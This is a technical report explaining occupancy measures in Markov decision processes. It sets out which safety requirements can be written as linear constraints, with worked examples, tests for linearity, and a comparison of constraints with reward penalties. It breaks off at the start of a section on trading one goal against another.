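# Which safety requirements can be written as linear constraints on occupancy measures

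## What is an occupancy measure, and what does a linear constraint on it say?

An occupancy measure is a table of how often, in expectation, an agent takes each action in each state of its environment. It comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions in operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards). The table is useful for keeping an agent within safety limits because many such limits can be written as linear inequalities on its entries. Finding the best behaviour under these inequalities is then a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The resulting framework is called the constrained Markov decision process, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe it as the prevalent formalism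 for safe reinforcement learning in recent years in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

Some safety requirements cannot be written as linear constraints on an occupancy measure. To tell which ones can, we need to define precisely what the measure's entries count.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Each state-action pair has a reward. From here on, the sets of states and actions are finite.

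A two-state MDP is enough to illustrate the theory. The agent starts in the state "working", where it chooses between two actions. "Careful" earns 1 and keeps the agent in "working". "Fast" earns 2, but with probability 0.2 it leads to the state "hazard". In "hazard" the agent has no choice of action, earns 0, and returns to "working" at the next step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, as in "when working, choose fast with probability 0.3". A history-dependent policy also depends on the past, as in "choose fast until the first hazard, then careful for ever". Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is one complete sequence of states and actions. Because each step is random, the same policy produces many trajectories, so we compare policies by averages over them.

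A process that never stops can accumulate infinite reward. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its original value. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, which *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) restates from earlier work. With γ = 0.9, a run then has a 10% chance of ending after every step and lasts ten steps on average, and the discounted sum is the expected sum up to the random end. This interpretation is often easier to picture for safety limits.

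### Four ways of counting visits

There are four occupancy measures in common use, and the choice among them depends on the task.

The per-time-step version gives, for each step h, the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses it for episodes of fixed length. It suits requirements on a particular step, and it can also handle totals over an episode. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula for both single-step and whole-episode limits, setting the cost to zero at every step to which a limit does not apply.

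The discounted version adds up visits over all time with weights γᵗ. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

x(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. It suits open-ended tasks in which early harm matters more than late harm, or in which nobody knows when the task will end.

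The total-visits version counts every visit without discounting until the process reaches an absorbing state, one that it never leaves. It suits tasks that finish, such as a delivery. However, some policies never reach the absorbing state, so the count may be infinite. Piunovskiy and Zhang allow such policies but assume conditions that prevent them from being optimal.

The long-run average version gives the fraction of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair as the run grows without bound. It suits equipment that operates indefinitely. *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) applies it to a queueing network. In a finite MDP, the fractions can depend on where the agent starts unless every stationary policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, whatever the start. Without that assumption, the linear program needs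 a second set of variables to account for the starting state.

The table shows the hazard entry of each measure in the example when the agent always chooses "fast".

| Occupancy measure | Sum of all entries | Hazard entry under "always fast" | A requirement it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per time step | 1 at each step | 0, 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 at steps 1 to 4 | At step 4 the chance of hazard is at most 10% |
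| Discounted | 1/(1 − γ), here 10 | 1.53 | Expected discounted hazard visits are at most 0.9 |
| Total visits | Expected steps before absorption | Infinite, as this process never ends | A delivery causes at most 0.01 collisions on average |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0.167 | The plant spends at most 5% of its time in hazard |

Many authors multiply the discounted version by 1 − γ so that its entries also sum to 1. This is harmless as long as the limits are multiplied by the same factor. Kushwaha and colleagues include the factor in their definition of x but not in their formulas for reward and cost, so anyone who copies their linear program has to multiply each limit by 1 − γ too. In the example, a limit of 0.9 on discounted hazard visits becomes 0.09 on the rescaled entry. If the limit stayed at 0.9, no policy could violate it, because the rescaled hazard entry never exceeds 0.153. From here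 on, this report uses the unscaled version.

### The flow constraints

An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers is usually not the occupancy measure of any policy. The agent can only leave a state as often as it arrives there, and it can only arrive by way of the transition probabilities. In the discounted case this gives one equation for each state s′:

Σₐ x(s′,a) = α(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

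The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′, since every visit involves exactly one action. On the right, α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum counts arrivals from all states, including s′ itself. The factor γ appears because an arrival happens one step after the action that caused it. These equations are called the flow constraints.

In the example, let x be the occupancy of "fast", y that of "careful" and h that of "hazard". The two flow constraints are

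x + y = 1 + 0.9 (y + 0.8x + h),

h = 0.9 · 0.2x = 0.18x.

Adding them shows that the three entries sum to 1 plus 0.9 times their sum, so the sum is 10. Therefore y = 10 − 1.18x. The only free number left is x, which ranges from 0, where the agent is always careful, to 10/1.18 ≈ 8.47, where it is always fast.

The geometry is the same in larger problems. Each flow constraint defines a flat surface in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and each condition x(s,a) ≥ 0 keeps only the points on one side of another flat surface. The remaining region is bounded because the entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ). A bounded region with finitely many flat faces is a polytope; in the example it is a line segment. Polytopes are convex, meaning that they contain the weighted average of any two of their points. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout,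 its occupancy measure is the weighted average of theirs.

Every corner of the polytope comes from a deterministic stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Piunovskiy and Zhang proved this for the set of finite occupancy measures in a model that counts total visits. The model also covers discounted problems, with γ treated as the probability of continuing at each step.

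Getting a policy back out of a point in the polytope takes one division:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b).

The probability of taking action a in state s is the occupancy of (s,a) divided by the occupancy of s. If the occupancy of s is zero, the agent never reaches s, so any choice of action there will do. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planning as first finding the best occupancy measure and then dividing to obtain the policy.

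The policy recovered by this division has the occupancy measure it came from. Once its action probabilities are fixed, the flow constraints become a system of equations whose only unknowns are the visits to each state. Substituting the system into itself n times gives the policy's true discounted visits over the first n steps plus a remainder that shrinks like γⁿ. The remainder vanishes as n grows, so the system's only solution is the policy's own occupancy. Every point of the polytope is therefore the occupancy measure of some policy, and a planner can search over the numbers x(s,a) knowing that the agent can carry out any solution it finds.

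### Memory does not enlarge the set

The flow constraints hold for history-dependent policies as well as stationary ones, because arrivals in s′ depend on how often the agent took each action in each state, not on how it chose them. So the occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy lies in the same polytope, and dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a stationary policy. In the discounted case, every history-dependent policy therefore has the same occupancy measure as some stationary one.

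Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with a single state and two actions, one that loops back and one that ends the episode. Suppose a policy loops twice and then stops, and let γ = 0.9. Its discounted count is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for looping and 0.81 for stopping. Looping therefore makes up 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70, of the total. A stationary policy that loops with this probability at every step has exactly the same two counts. Its trajectories are different, though, because the original policy always takes three actions, while about 30% of the stationary policy's runs stop at the first action and others go on for much longer.

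Laroche and colleagues knew of no earlier formal proof of the equivalence, but Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, attribute one to a 1988 paper by Borkar and note that the argument extends from countable to much more general state spaces. They add that the equivalence can fail without discounting, although it still holds in absorbing MDPs, where every policy reaches the absorbing state in finite expected time. For the per-time-step measure, a stationary policy is generally not enough, since the probabilities may change from one step to the next. The matching policy has to depend on the state and the step number, but on nothing else about the past.

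### A linear constraint is a limit on an expected cost

Suppose that each state-action pair has a cost c(s,a), such as fuel burned, or 1 for a hazard and 0 for anything else. The cost of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the costs along it. Efroni and colleagues give the per-time-step form of the argument that links this to occupancy. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected cost at one step is each c(s,a) times the probability of that pair at that step. Adding up over time with the weights γᵗ and grouping the terms by pair gives

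expected discounted cost = Σₛ,ₐ c(s,a) x(s,a).

A policy's expected cost is the inner product of its occupancy measure and the cost table c(s,a), computed by multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results. Expected reward is computed the same way, with r(s,a) in place of c(s,a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure are therefore interchangeable for any such objective, and *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) treats them as a single point of the polytope.

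The identity also works in reverse. Take any linear constraint on the occupancy measure,

Σₛ,ₐ w(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d,

and treat the weight w(s,a) as the cost of taking action a in state s. The constraint is then a limit of d on the expected value of that cost. Weights may be negative, so a minimum requirement ("at least this much time on inspection") is the same kind of constraint with its signs reversed, and an equality is a pair of inequalities. Linear constraints on occupancy and limits on expected additive costs are therefore the same set of requirements. "Additive" matters here: each step contributes an amount that depends only on the state and action at that step, and the contributions add up. "Expected" matters as well, since a single trajectory may exceed the limit by a wide margin while the average respects it.

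A constrained MDP is an MDP in which the agent maximises expected reward subject to limits d₁, …, dₘ on m expected costs. In terms of occupancy the problem is:

maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to the flow constraint for every state,

Σₛ,ₐ cᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

and x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The objective and constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear program. It has one variable per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per safety limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, but the idea is older, and Altman and Shwartz credit Derman, and later Hordijk and Kallenberg, with linear programs for the finite long-run average problem. If the state space is countably infinite, the program has infinitely many variables, and Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*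 develops finite approximations to it.

The program requires the transition probabilities and grows with the number of states, so Kushwaha and colleagues recommend it for problems of moderate size. In an ordinary MDP, a planner can use a simpler method, working backwards from the end and picking the best action in each state separately. Efroni and colleagues point out that this may fail when total cost is limited. The best action in one state then depends on how much of the limit the agent is likely to use up in the others.

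### The example solved

In the working/hazard example, the reward is y + 2x. Substituting y = 10 − 1.18x gives 10 + 0.82x, which increases with x, so without a safety limit the agent always chooses "fast". If we limit the expected discounted number of hazard visits to 0.9, the constraint is 0.18x ≤ 0.9, or x ≤ 5, because hazard occupancy is 0.18x. The best choice is then x = 5, which gives y = 4.1.

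| Policy | Fast (x) | Careful (y) | Hazard (0.18x) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Best within the limit | 5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Always fast | 8.47 | 0 | 1.53 | 16.95 |

The division recovers the policy, which chooses "fast" in "working" with probability 5/9.1, or about 0.549. The limit reduces the reward by 2.85 compared with always choosing "fast".

Randomness is essential here because one of the two deterministic stationary policies breaks the limit and the other earns only 10. The single limit cuts the line segment at x = 5, creating a new corner that doesn't correspond to any deterministic stationary policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang show that, under mild conditions and with non-negative costs, a problem with J limits has an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies.

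Replacing the limit with a penalty on hazards does not remove the need for randomization either. If each discounted hazard visit reduces the agent's reward by λ, its net reward is 10 + 0.82x − 0.18λx. The best policy is always fast for λ below 0.82/0.18, about 4.56, and always careful for λ above that. At exactly the threshold, every policy is equally good, so no penalty singles out the probability 0.549. The threshold is also the rate at which reward would increase as the limit is relaxed.

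The agent can also reach the same optimum by tossing a biased coin once, at the start, and then being always fast with probability 0.59 or always careful with probability 0.41. Its expected counts are still 5, 4.1 and 0.9. (The stationary policy chooses fast with a lower probability, 0.549, because an agent that is always fast loses time to hazards and makes fewer choices in "working".) Under the coin toss, 41% of runs never meet a hazard, and the rest average 1.53 discounted hazard visits. Under the stationary policy, every run starts with the same risk. An operator may well accept one policy and refuse the other, but no constraint on the occupancy measure, linear or otherwise, can distinguish them.

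## How can one tell whether a requirement fits the linear form?

A requirement divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It fits the linear form if a finite list of linear constraints on the occupancy measure accepts exactly the same policies. We can check this with three tests, in this order:

1. Equal occupancy: do two policies with the same occupancy measure always get the same verdict?
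2. Mixing: if two policies are acceptable, is it also acceptable to toss a coin at the start and follow one of them throughout?
3. Half-spaces: do finitely many linear constraints describe the whole acceptable set?

Every linear constraint passes all three tests. It depends only on a policy's occupancy measure, and if two policies each keep an expected cost below d, so does any random choice between them. The half-space test restates the definition, so passing it is enough to show that a requirement is linear, but it is hard to apply directly. Each of the other two can rule out a requirement with a single counterexample. A requirement that fails the equal-occupancy test may become linear once the state includes some memory. One that fails only the half-space test is still convex, so other optimisation methods can handle it.

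### Equal occupancy

Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing "safe" or "risky" each time, and the state is only the step number. One policy tosses a fair coin at each step and takes the risky action on heads. Another tosses a fair coin once at the start, then takes the risky action at both steps if it lands heads and the safe action at both if it lands tails. Under either policy, the chance of a risky action is 1/2 at each step, so the two have the same occupancy measure, with or without discounting.

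| | Separate coins | Single coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a risky action at each step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected number of risky actions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one risky action | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of two risky actions | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An operator who allows at most a 60% chance of any risky action accepts the single-coin policy and rejects the separate-coins policy. An operator who can absorb one accident but not two, and so allows at most a 30% chance of two risky actions, does the opposite. No function of the occupancy measure, linear or otherwise, can express either rule. A limit on the expected number of risky actions fits the linear form, but it either allows both policies or rules out both.

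*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure generate the same trajectories with the same probabilities. This holds because division recovers a stationary policy from its occupancy measure, so the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they reach. The theorem does not contradict the example, because only the separate-coins policy is stationary. The single-coin policy's action at step 2 depends on its action at step 1.

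Subramani and colleagues point out this restriction. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective for a reinforcement learning agent by asking which rankings of stationary policies each can express. Objectives based on occupancy measures are among the most expressive, while reward machines, which give rewards based on a few remembered facts about the past, are among the least. But if history-dependent policies are allowed, a reward machine can give different amounts of reward to two policies with the same occupancy measure, so it can express rankings that no occupancy-based objective can.

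Whether a requirement passes the equal-occupancy test thus depends on which policies the agent may use. If the agent can use only stationary policies, every requirement about trajectory probabilities passes. The set of acceptable occupancy measures may still have a shape that linear constraints can't describe, which the other two tests check.

### Mixing

Tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives a weighted average of their occupancy measures. If a requirement has passed the equal-occupancy test, the mixing test therefore checks whether the set of acceptable occupancy measures is convex, as long as it uses biased coins as well as fair ones.

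Either-or requirements typically don't fit the linear form. Suppose a delivery robot can take the north or the south corridor, and the building manager wants one of them, no matter which, to be permanently free of robots. Always taking the north corridor is acceptable, and so is always taking the south. Tossing a coin each morning is not, because people can't rely on either corridor being clear. The requirement depends only on occupancy, since it is met when either corridor has zero expected visits, but no set of linear constraints can allow both fixed routes and exclude the coin toss.

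The order of the tests matters because a rule that fails the equal-occupancy test can still pass the mixing test. One example is the rule that the chance of two risky actions must be at most 30%. If two policies each satisfy this rule, so does a policy that picks one of them by coin toss. But the rule is not a convex constraint on occupancy, because it fails the equal-occupancy test.

If the agent is restricted to stationary policies, the equal-occupancy test succeeds, but the set of acceptable occupancy measures is not convex. Suppose one policy takes the risky action with probability 1 at step 1 and 0.3 at step 2, and another has these probabilities swapped. Each has a 30% chance of taking two risky actions, and so does an agent that picks one of the two policies by a fair coin toss at the start. That agent has a 0.65 chance of taking the risky action at each step. The stationary policy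 with the same occupancy chooses independently at the two steps, so its chance of taking two risky actions is 0.65², or about 42%. A planner that searches over occupancy measures, selects this one and recovers a policy by division would end up with the 42% policy.

### Finitely many half-spaces

A linear constraint keeps the points on one side of a flat surface, a region called a half-space. Intersecting the polytope of occupancy measures with finitely many half-spaces gives a set with only flat faces. A requirement whose acceptable set has a curved boundary therefore cannot be written as finitely many linear constraints, even if the set is convex.

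The two-step example also shows this. Keep the agent to stationary policies and let p₁ and p₂ be its chances of a risky action at the two steps. The chance of at least one risky action is at most 60% when

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≥ 0.4.

The points that satisfy this requirement form a convex set, but part of its boundary is curved, so replacing the curve with a single straight line misclassifies some policies. The constraint p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.6 never accepts an unacceptable policy, but it rejects the policy with p₁ = p₂ = 0.35, whose chance of a risky action is only about 58%. The looser constraint p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.735 touches the curve and accepts every acceptable policy, but it also accepts p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0, where the chance is 70%. Using more lines reduces these errors, but no finite number eliminates them.

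### Separating good policies from bad ones

Listing some good and bad policies is often easier than describing the whole acceptable set. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows when linear constraints can separate two finite lists of stationary policies, so that every good policy satisfies all the constraints and every bad policy violates at least one. Such constraints exist exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the good policies' occupancy measures, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

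One direction of the proof repeats the mixing test. If a bad policy's occupancy is a weighted average of good ones, then for any cost table its expected cost is the same weighted average of their costs, so it satisfies every limit that the good policies all satisfy. For the other direction, suppose that a bad policy's occupancy lies outside the hull of the good ones. The hull of finitely many points is closed and convex, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a flat surface with the hull on one side and the outside point on the other. This surface gives a linear constraint that the good policies satisfy and the bad policy violates. One such constraint per bad policy is enough, so the list needs at most as many constraints as there are bad policies.

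Fewer constraints may be enough, since one can rule out several bad policies at once. Miura shows that a single constraint is enough exactly when the convex hulls of the good and bad policies do not intersect.

The condition is easy to check in a small problem, although Miura leaves an algorithm to future work. For each bad policy, we check whether its occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This check is a small linear program with one unknown weight per good policy.

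If all the listed policies are deterministic, separation is always possible as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. This is because the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the polytope, and a corner is never a weighted average of other points. Two deterministic policies share an occupancy measure only if they differ solely in states that they never visit.

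We can write the constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to every state-action pair that the bad policy would choose and 0 to all others. The bad policy then incurs a cost of 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted cost is 10. Any policy that ever departs from it has a lower discounted cost. A limit just below 10 therefore excludes the bad policy and allows every good policy in a finite list.

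Such a limit also admits policies that behave like the bad one nearly all the time. Finite lists do not include these policies, but a planner searching the polytope can choose them. A requirement that covers every stochastic policy may have infinitely many bad policies to exclude, and writing one constraint for each would not give a finite list. The half-space test is therefore needed as well as the mixing test.

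### Exactly one of two actions

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, a and b. The agent starts on the left, and we assume that either action takes it to the other state. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two of the four deterministic policies do this, and they form the pattern of the logical operation "exclusive or".

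With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 on the left and 4.74 on the right. Miura separates the good policies from the bad with two constraints, which require the discounted number of times the agent uses b to be at least 2 and at most 8.

| Policy | Discounted uses of b | Within the limits? | Does the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | 0 | No | No |
| a on the left, b on the right | 4.74 | Yes | Yes |
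| b on the left, a on the right | 5.26 | Yes | Yes |
| b in both states | 10 | No | No |
| b with probability 0.5 in both states | 5 | Yes | No |
| b with probability 0.2 in both states | 2 | Yes | No |

The constraints classify the four deterministic policies correctly, but not the stochastic ones. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing b on the left and on the right, the constraints accept every policy with 2 ≤ 5.26p + 4.74q ≤ 8. These policies cover about 84% of the square of possible values of p and q, but only two of them do the task.

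Tighter constraints would help only up to a point. The tightest possible ones leave just the line segment between the two good policies, where p + q = 1. They still allow the policy that picks each action with equal probability in both states, because its occupancy measure is halfway between those of the good policies. It is also halfway between those of the two bad policies, so the segments joining each pair meet there, and no single linear constraint can separate the good pair from the bad pair.

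These extra policies matter once there is a reward to maximise. Suppose b earns 2 on the left and 1 on the right, while a earns nothing. The best policy within Miura's limits always uses b on the left and uses it with probability 0.58 on the right, for a reward of about 13.3. The better of the two good policies earns 10.5, so a linear program would choose the first policy, which uses b in both states. Abel and colleagues give a similar but more familiar task, which is to move in the same direction everywhere on a grid, whichever direction that is. Any linear constraints that accept "always left" and "always up" also accept a policy that mixes the two.

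### A constraint is not a penalty

Replacing a constraint with a penalty changes the problem, even though both are linear in the occupancy measure. A penalty subtracts from the reward whenever the agent does what the constraint limits. This can change which points of the polytope are optimal, but only a constraint removes points from it.

Abel and colleagues asked whether a reward function that depends only on the current state and action (or the transition) can make a given set of deterministic policies optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. No such reward function exists in the two-state example. The occupancy measures of the two good policies have the same sum as those of the two bad ones, so their rewards do too. If both good policies earn the maximum, the bad ones must earn it as well.

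Suppose instead that only one policy is unacceptable, the one that uses b in both states. A single constraint, at most 8 uses of b, rules it out and allows the other three deterministic policies. No reward can make exactly those three optimal, because the same sum implies that the fourth would then be optimal too. A penalty on b ranks the bad policy last, but it also ranks "a in both states" first, so the agent would stop using b, whereas the constraint doesn't affect the choice among policies within the limit.

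Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that made exactly their members optimal. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

For a constrained MDP, the failure is clearest when the best policy is stochastic. In the working/hazard example, the only penalty that makes the best policy optimal, about 4.56 per discounted hazard visit, makes every other policy optimal too. At that penalty, the value of being in "working" is 10 and the value of being in the hazard is 4.44. "Careful" earns 1 and keeps the agent in "working", for a total of 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10. "Fast" earns 2 but leads to the hazard with probability 0.2, so its total is also 2 +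 0.9 · (0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 4.44) = 10.

This agrees with duality theory, which links a constrained problem to one with penalties. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) shows that the optimal policy of a constrained MDP is greedy for a modified reward, meaning that it uses only actions with the highest value under that reward. Only constraints that hold with equality at the optimum change the reward. When several actions tie for the highest value, the constraint is still needed to determine the proportions in which the policy uses them.

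No choice of reward would avoid the tie. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for any reward on states and actions, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only optimal actions in each state. So if a policy that mixes "fast" and "careful" is optimal, always choosing "fast" and always choosing "careful" are optimal too. They give the example that no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the unique optimal policy.

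Skalse and Abate's main results concern the ranking of all policies. They argue that a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment. For a constrained objective, their ranking places every policy that satisfies the constraint above every policy that violates it. It orders the satisfying policies by the main reward and the violating ones by how close they come to satisfying the constraint. They prove that no single reward on states and actions produces this ranking, except in three degenerate cases: every policy satisfies the constraint, no policy does better than just satisfying it, or the constraint and the main reward already rank policies identically.

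The proof first shows that any such reward would have to rank policies like a weighted sum of the main reward and the constrained quantity. The working/hazard example illustrates the rest of the proof. Let x be the discounted number of times the agent chooses "fast". Policies must rank higher as x goes from 0 to 5, where the limit is reached, and lower as x goes from 5 to 8.47. But the expected total of any reward on states and actions is a straight-line function of x, so it cannot rise until 5 and then fall.

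Many operators don't need a full ranking. If they only want the best policy within the limit, they may not care how the violations compare. A penalty can find the best policy if that policy is deterministic and no other policy ties with it. In the example, this requires a limit loose enough for "always fast" to satisfy it, or so strict that only "always careful" does.

Subramani and colleagues consider the most general reward with memory, which assigns a number to each whole trajectory and is averaged over trajectories. They show that it cannot express the objective of producing a certain trajectory with at least some threshold probability, with no preference among probabilities above the threshold. To encourage the trajectory at all, the reward must be higher for it than for the alternatives, and then a higher probability is always better. Applying a step function to the average, equal to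 1 above the threshold and 0 below, does express the objective. A constraint also compares an average with a limit, which no reward inside the average can do.

The difference also affects algorithms. Many methods for constrained problems are primal-dual, meaning they alternate between improving the policy for the current penalty and adjusting the penalty according to whether the agent is over the limit. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a simple problem in which no weighted combination of the rewards induces the desired policy, so these methods can fail to find it. They address this by adding the penalties to the agent's state and continuing to update them while the agent runs. In a continuing version of the working/hazard problem, such an agent would work fast while the penalty is low and carefully once it has risen,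 and this switching would produce the required average.

*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of problems, those whose objective is a convex function of the occupancy measure. The class includes constrained MDPs, and the paper shows that fixed rewards on states and actions cannot express the class as a whole. Keeping constraints separate is also practical because, as Csaba Szepesvári observes in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives.

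### Constraints fitted to one environment

Miura's theorem uses the occupancy measures of the listed policies, which depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. A constraint that separates good policies from bad ones in one environment may therefore fail in another with the same states, actions and task.

The limits of 2 and 8 on the use of b, for example, can reject good policies if the transitions or γ change. Suppose the agent still moves from left to right after its first action but then stays on the right forever. With γ = 0.9, it makes 1 discounted visit to the left and 9 to the right. The good policy that uses b on the right does so 9 times, above the upper limit, and the good policy that uses b on the left does so once, below the lower limit. Both violate the constraints, while the policy that chooses at random still satisfies them. If we instead keep the original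 transitions and lower γ to 0.5, the only policy within the limits is the one that always uses b, which is a bad policy.

Looser limits, such as 0.5 and 9.5, would fix the first failure, and one set of numbers can sometimes work for several environments. For rewards, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a common solution whenever one exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Skalse and Abate add that fitting a reward to a particular environment requires detailed knowledge of it, which a reinforcement learning agent is not usually supposed to need.

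A limit on expected hazard visits is less fragile than a constraint fitted to lists of policies because its weights come from the requirement itself, with 1 for a hazard and 0 for everything else. If the floor becomes more slippery, different policies will satisfy the limit, but it will still limit hazard visits. The fitted weights have no such meaning, so the designer must recheck them whenever the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

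## How are "reach the goal" and "never enter the danger zone" written as linear constraints?

People usually state these requirements as limits on the probability that a trajectory ever reaches a state. For example, a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 0.95, or enter the stairwell with probability at most 0.01. An occupancy measure instead gives the expected number of visits to a state, which differs from the probability of ever reaching it because one trajectory can visit the same state several times.

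In the working/hazard example, an agent that always chooses "fast" for four steps is in the hazard with probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, so it makes 0.528 hazard visits on average. Its chance of at least one visit is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The average is 0.04 higher because it counts both visits when a trajectory enters the hazard at step 2, returns to work and enters it again at step 4.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato et al., 2024) writes "the trajectory stayed safe" as a product with one factor per step, equal to 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise. The expectation of this product depends on whether the unsafe steps fall in the same trajectories or in different ones. The limit on the chance of any risky action failed the equal-occupancy test for the same reason.

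### Counting first entries

If no trajectory can enter the danger zone more than once, the number of entries is 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of entering. So we can make the requirement linear by ensuring that second entries can't happen in the system being modelled, or by counting only the first entry.

If entering the zone ends the task, as a crash does, we can make the zone absorbing. The probability of ever entering it is then

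Σₛ,ₐ P(danger|s,a) x(s,a),

where the sum covers the states outside the zone, x counts total visits without discounting, and P(danger|s,a) is the chance that the action leads straight into the zone. This is a linear function of x whose weights are transition probabilities.

If the agent carries on after entering the zone, the state must record whether it has already entered. Schmid and colleagues add one bit to the state, which is 1 while the trajectory has been safe and changes permanently to 0 at the first unsafe state. An entry counts only if it changes the bit. In the four-step example, the probability that the agent is in "working" with the bit still at 1 is 1, 0.8 and 0.64 at the first three steps. Multiplying the sum, 2.44, by 0.2 gives the correct probability of entering the zone, 0.488.

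The bit at most doubles the number of states. It also lets the policy depend on whether the agent has already met a hazard, and an optimal policy will often use this information. After the first hazard, further hazards do not change the probability of meeting at least one, so the limit no longer discourages them. An operator who minds the second hazard as much as the first should limit the expected number of hazard visits instead, or as well.

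### A linear program for several goals

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard linear program for reaching goals. Each of k goals is a set of target states, and the agent must reach goal i with probability at least rᵢ. All targets are absorbing. (If the agent has to pass through one target and go on to another, the state must first record which ones it has reached.)

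The procedure begins by deleting every state from which no sequence of actions can reach any target. Whatever probability would have flowed into the deleted states goes to a dead end that the program ignores. For each remaining non-target state s and action a, there is a variable x(s,a) ≥ 0, the expected total number of times that the agent takes a in s. For each target g there is a variable e(g) ≥ 0, the expected number of entries into g. The constraints are

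Σₐ x(s′,a) = α(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every non-target state s′,

e(g) = Σₛ,ₐ P(g|s,a) x(s,a) for every target g,

Σ e(g) ≥ rᵢ for every goal i, summing over the targets that belong to it.

The first line is the earlier flow constraint with γ = 1. The sum in the second line covers only non-target states, so it excludes the endless self-transitions of an absorbing target. The sum therefore equals the expected number of first entries, which is the probability of reaching g.

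The deletions are necessary because undiscounted visit counts can be infinite. An agent that enters a region with no exit and no target stays there forever. Flow would enter the region and never leave, so no finite values x(s,a) could satisfy the equations.

Even after we delete these states, some expected visit counts can be infinite, because an agent may loop forever in a state it could leave. Etessami and colleagues show that we can ignore policies that allow this. If the agent reaches a point from which its policy will never take it to a target, we can replace the rest of the policy with one that has some chance of doing so, without reducing the probability of reaching any goal. The agent then has a positive chance of reaching a target from every remaining state, so all its expected visit counts are finite.

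Dividing x(s,a) by the total for its state then gives a stationary policy, as in the discounted case. Etessami and colleagues also prove that memory would not help. They argue by contradiction, because an arbitrary policy's occupancy measure may have infinite entries and so cannot be the starting point. Suppose a policy with memory reached the goals with probabilities that no stationary policy could match. The combinations of probabilities that stationary policies can achieve form a convex set, so some non-negative weights would give the policy with memory a higher weighted sum than any stationary policy. But this weighted sum is an expected reward, received on first entry to a goal, and some deterministic stationary policy always maximises such a reward.

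### Trading one goal against another

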